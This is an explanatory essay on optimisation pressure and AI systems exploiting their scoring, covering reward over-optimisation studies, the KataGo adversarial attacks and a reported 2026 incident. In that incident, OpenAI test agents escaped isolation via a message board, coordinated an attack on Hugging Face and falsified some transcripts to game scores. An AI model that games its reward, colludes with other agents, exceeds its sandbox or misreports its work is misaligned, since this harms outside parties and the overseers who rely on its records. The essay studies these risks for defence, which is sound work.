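The reply is correct about the theorems, but someone still has to decide whose losses to minimise. Hardt and colleagues' Jury maximises accuracy without counting the burden on applicants of adapting to the rule. Milli and colleagues kept essentially the same game but counted that burden, and the most accurate threshold was no longer clearly the best one. A face recognition system that recognises people in disguise works equally well against a fugitive and a dissident, so proving that it is robust doesn't settle whether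 to build it. The designer also has to know who will operate the system and who will want to avoid it.

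## AI systems that exploit their own objectives

A language model can come to exploit the rule that scores it without wanting anything, unlike loan applicants, who adapt to a scoring rule because they want the loan. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model towards answers that scored highly, and if the scoring contains an error, these include answers that exploit it. This is called optimisation pressure. Searching for the highest score on a measure finds the measure's errors, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers disagree about whether designers should therefore treat the AI system itself as an adversary.

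### The case for a security mindset

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* sets out AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that designers should examine their own proposals as an attacker would. It gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that takes whatever actions bring it the most reward. Hutter imagined that programmers would control the reward signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. The agent would still be working as designed, because reward is its only goal.

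Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Those activities would raise its score, but it could score far higher by setting up sources of encrypted data that look random and then revealing the key, which would let it compress each stream to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had not considered the activities that would raise the score most.

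The article compares the logic of ordinary engineering with that of security:

bridge: there is a design d that stands up

cipher: there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d survives a

A designer who writes an objective for a capable system is claiming that no available action scores higher than the intended one. If the system can search through more actions than the designer can, the designer's failure to think of a better-scoring action is weak evidence for this claim. Yudkowsky therefore wants designers to presume that a proposal is flawed until it has survived determined attempts to break it.

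Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't reliably contain a system far more capable than themselves, so the first line of defence has to be "an AI that does not want to hurt you", with containment only as a backup. One proposed test is whether the system would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the design is wrong even if the system is too weak to do that harm, just as NASA would fix a space probe whose software crashes only when seven planets line up.

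A commenter on the article separates two worries. The first is that a developer may train a system to maximise X and regret getting so much of it, as with AIXI. The second is that training for X may produce a system that pursues something else. The commenter accepts that designers should expect maximisers to maximise well, but finds it "considerably more speculative" to assume that training may produce a malicious superintelligence. A reply says that a sufficiently advanced system with a different goal might pretend to pursue X, so good behaviour in tests would not rule this out.

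### Does training think back?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, replies that the principles governing training don't "think back". If a filter stops 99% of new attacks, attackers look for the remaining 1% and share what they find, and soon the filter stops almost nothing. But if a training method produces a well-behaved model 99 times out of 100, it should work equally well next time, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, doesn't adapt to get around it.

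Pope also doubts that intuitions carry over from one field to the other. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of some neural networks without losing much performance, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Attacks on chat models come from users, and the models don't themselves steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaks. Pope doesn't think a model needs perfect robustness to have good values. Enough pain or exhaustion would make anyone behave badly, and what matters is whether a person or a model tries to avoid such situations.

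Pope and Yudkowsky both accept that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it exists, and both want to avoid creating one. They disagree about how hard that is, and about whether security is a useful guide before such a system exists.

Defenders of the security mindset answer that training can expose a mistake without being hostile. Developers rely on assumptions, such as that reviewers will notice dangerous code. A more capable model doesn't undermine a true assumption, but it is more likely to learn behaviour that works only because an assumption is false. Suppose a developer rewards a model for fast programs and penalises every security flaw that reviewers find. A weak model writes flaws that reviewers catch. A strong one sometimes writes flaws they can't see, receives the full reward, and so learns to write more of them. The developer would be better off with a weaker model, and on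 this view that conflict is enough to make the situation adversarial.

This answer has gaps. A nuclear reactor can't learn, but it can still fail because its design relied on a false assumption, so the danger doesn't always come from the system's intelligence. A model might also learn that an assumption is false and never act on it. The answer is most convincing when the false assumption is about the score, because training then directly rewards the model for exploiting that assumption.

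Selection can have this effect even when no plan is involved. The biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. The numbers fell because some populations developed more slowly or became less fertile, and others ate more of their own eggs and larvae.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Chat models undergo a similar kind of selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the chat model to score well with the reward model. Researchers had often noticed that too much of this training makes answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this effect.

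Measuring the decline with real people would have required a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose output they called the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

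The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To express how much optimisation this applies, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

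best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d)

R is the improvement over the original model's average answer. The constant α reflects how much the first steps help, and β how quickly further steps start to do damage. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

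| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

In this example, the answer with the highest proxy score among 24 million is no better than one picked at random. A developer tracking only the proxy score would see it rise throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

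Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, choosing an answer that scores 2 points higher on the proxy then yields 1 extra point of true quality, so more selection still improves the answers.

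This account doesn't assume that the model is scheming. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

Their results also give the optimists some support. A chat model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance. If capability alone exposed flaws in the judge, the larger model should have done worse. But they compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

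Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping the training early. The formula also suggests that developers can raise the final gold score by training a new reward model at intervals. Dividing the same total distance into k equal rounds raises the score by β·d·ln k if α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues assumed but didn't test.

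### Later measurements

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on people's comparisons. They still over-optimise, because the comparisons are an imperfect record of what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't cure the problem and may have made it worse.

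*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) considers the number of comparisons, M, together with the KL budget, K. Performance grows roughly in proportion to

√( min{ ln M, K } )

Once K passes a level set by ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit. To double that level, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. This law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

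All three studies used a model as the final judge, so they miss another kind of error that Gao and colleagues describe, in which people themselves prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

A much better judge might leave less to exploit. The game of Go is a good test of this because programs play it far better than people do. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture the other side's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself, so its training opponent was always as strong as it was. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches ahead before each move.

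In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the weights. The first version tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this opponent lost all 1,000 games.

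They trained a new opponent against the corrected program, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The new opponent also beat the original KataGo, without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
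|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost most games to an opponent whose training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

The opponent is weak enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people used the trick against several other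 Go programs.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practise. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Years of play by people trying to win with ordinary Go had revealed very little about how KataGo would perform against someone searching for its mistakes.

### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old opponent won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

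Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and its opponent in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced many variants of the attack. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was to blame. They trained new attackers against each defence:

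| Defence | Attackers' win rates against it |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Up to 92%; 56% at 65,536 visits against a later version |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Up to 90%; 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Most of the attackers still captured rings, whose shapes differed in ways that hardly matter to a person. One attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new trick. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. That attacker needed only 6% as much computing power as the program it beat.

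The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, an attacker trained with little computing power won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping a known, unchanging attack takes little computing power. Finding new attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defender. They suggest finding ways to generate varied attacks with less computing power, or changing how the programs learn in the first place. A beginner can learn to watch out for rings after one explanation, while KataGo needed many examples and still failed on slightly different ones.

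### When one model judges another

A chat model trained against a reward model is in much the same position as the opponent trained against KataGo. Each can make attempts freely during training and see the results, without needing the weights of the model it is trained against. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of the KataGo work, argues that this kind of exploitation threatens many plans for aligning advanced AI, because they rely on one model to train or check another.

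The essay rates the risk, by judgement rather than measurement, according to how directly the main model gains from fooling its judge. It puts training against a learned reward in the highest category. Copying human demonstrations is less risky because the model gains nothing by finding strange inputs, but the essay predicts that this method will reach only about human ability. Using a tool to check a finished model is also safer than using it to supply the training signal, unless developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

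KataGo shows that a judge can be far better than people on average and still have a serious flaw that a search can find. Reward models may be easier to exploit because they judge open-ended answers, whereas a finished game of Go has a definite winner. Unlike KataGo's developer, however, developers who use a reward model control the search against it. They can choose a smaller n, stop training early or collect new judgements on answers that score suspiciously well.

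A second judge of a different kind, such as a human, may also help, since any amateur could have seen that KataGo's opponent played badly. A second model is a less reliable check, because separately developed Go programs shared the weakness, including one with a different kind of network.

### The attack on Hugging Face

By 2026, AI agents were capable enough that the dispute was no longer limited to games and thought experiments. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood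 Research, another non-profit, took part in the investigation. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested only one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

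The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. Because of mistakes in the test, many agents had tasks they could pass only by cheating. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, though METR's understanding is that it would not have.

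METR looked mostly at a single week and missed a small part of the agents' communication. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, it relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. Its main findings about numbers and coordination don't depend on a subtle reading of any one transcript, but its conclusion about motive is less certain.

### What the attack means for the dispute

Pope could point out that the July attack began with flawed tasks and a score that agents could hope to game. METR's findings suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score, not out of ill will. Better tasks and training might therefore have prevented the attack without designers having to assume that the agents were hostile.

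Yudkowsky's argument predicted the behaviour better, though. The agents looked for weaknesses in the test, in the barriers between them and in the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, much as human attackers would. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a developer would have been wrong to treat the agents' own records as honest. It made little difference to the people defending Hugging Face whether the agents wanted to harm the company or to pass a test.

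The incident also shows a weakness in the comparison between a 99% filter and a 99% training method. Only a small minority of OpenAI's agents joined the message board, but they shared discoveries and recruited others. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. Pope's figure describes how often training runs produce a good model, not how many copies behave at work, but a low failure rate is still much less reassuring if the agents that fail can find each other.

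Not knowing what people wanted doesn't explain such behaviour either. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the organisation had already found AI systems cheating on its evaluations even though their reasoning showed that they knew users didn't want this. Clearer instructions may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

Other companies have had similar problems. According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported incidents in which agents escaped their isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across all major AI companies. These counts don't show how often agents cheat, because they leave out the runs in which agents behaved well. Even if agents cheated in only 1% of runs, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 incidents. A low rate also wouldn't prove that a model has no general tendency to cheat, since it may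 only have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that developers test for.

### Remedies for accidents and for attacks

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety engineering from security engineering. Safety engineers mainly try to prevent accidents. They estimate how often each fault occurs and reduce the most harmful ones, which works because faults don't adapt. Security engineers protect a system from attackers who adapt. A fault might occur by accident once in a million uses, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time, so security engineers plan for the worst case.

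A model that exploits its score doesn't belong fully to either group. It may have no harmful intent, but its errors aren't random, because optimisation pressure concentrates them where the score is wrong. The effect of a remedy therefore depends on which problem the designer has:

| Remedy | Accidents | Outside attackers | Models that exploit a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on past failures | Works if new failures resemble old ones | Attackers change their method | Works until the search finds another error |
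| Correct impossible tasks and faulty scores | Helps | Has little effect | Removes a reason to cheat |
| Stop optimising earlier | Has little effect | Not possible, since attackers decide how long to search | Helps, since the developer controls the search |
| Test with adaptive attacks | Finds some rare faults | Essential | Essential for the judge |
| Restrict access to networks and tools | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

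Designers should not discard a remedy because it fails against one kind of threat. Qi and colleagues note that safety training clearly reduces accidental harm from chat models, even though determined users can bypass it. They also cite evidence that some defences against adversarial examples, though broken by attackers, still make image classifiers more robust to ordinary noise and blur.

Restricting access is the most useful remedy when nobody yet knows why a system misbehaves, because a reliable barrier between a test and the internet keeps agents out of other people's systems whether they are careless or malicious. But designers have to build these barriers to the standard of security engineering. OpenAI's separation of its agents might have been enough if none of them had looked for a way to communicate.

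*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recommends red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and monitoring to find both accidental failures and security weaknesses. Monitoring serves a different purpose in each case. If the system might falsify its own records, the developer also needs records that the system can't change.

After the July attack, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or review the investigations. Aviation authorities investigate crashes in a similar way, but METR also wants investigators to establish the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

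If rules mention only accidents or only attacks, companies may neglect the other. Medical device makers in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues warn that AI companies could overlook security in the same way if lawmakers write rules about "safety" and companies take the word to mean accidents. The choice of word can also affect who is liable. In the United States, a company that released a model without safeguards might be liable for the harm it caused, but a court might not hold the company responsible if it followed best practice and an attacker got around the safeguards. It is unclear how a court would treat harm that a company's own AI agents cause while pursuing a test score.
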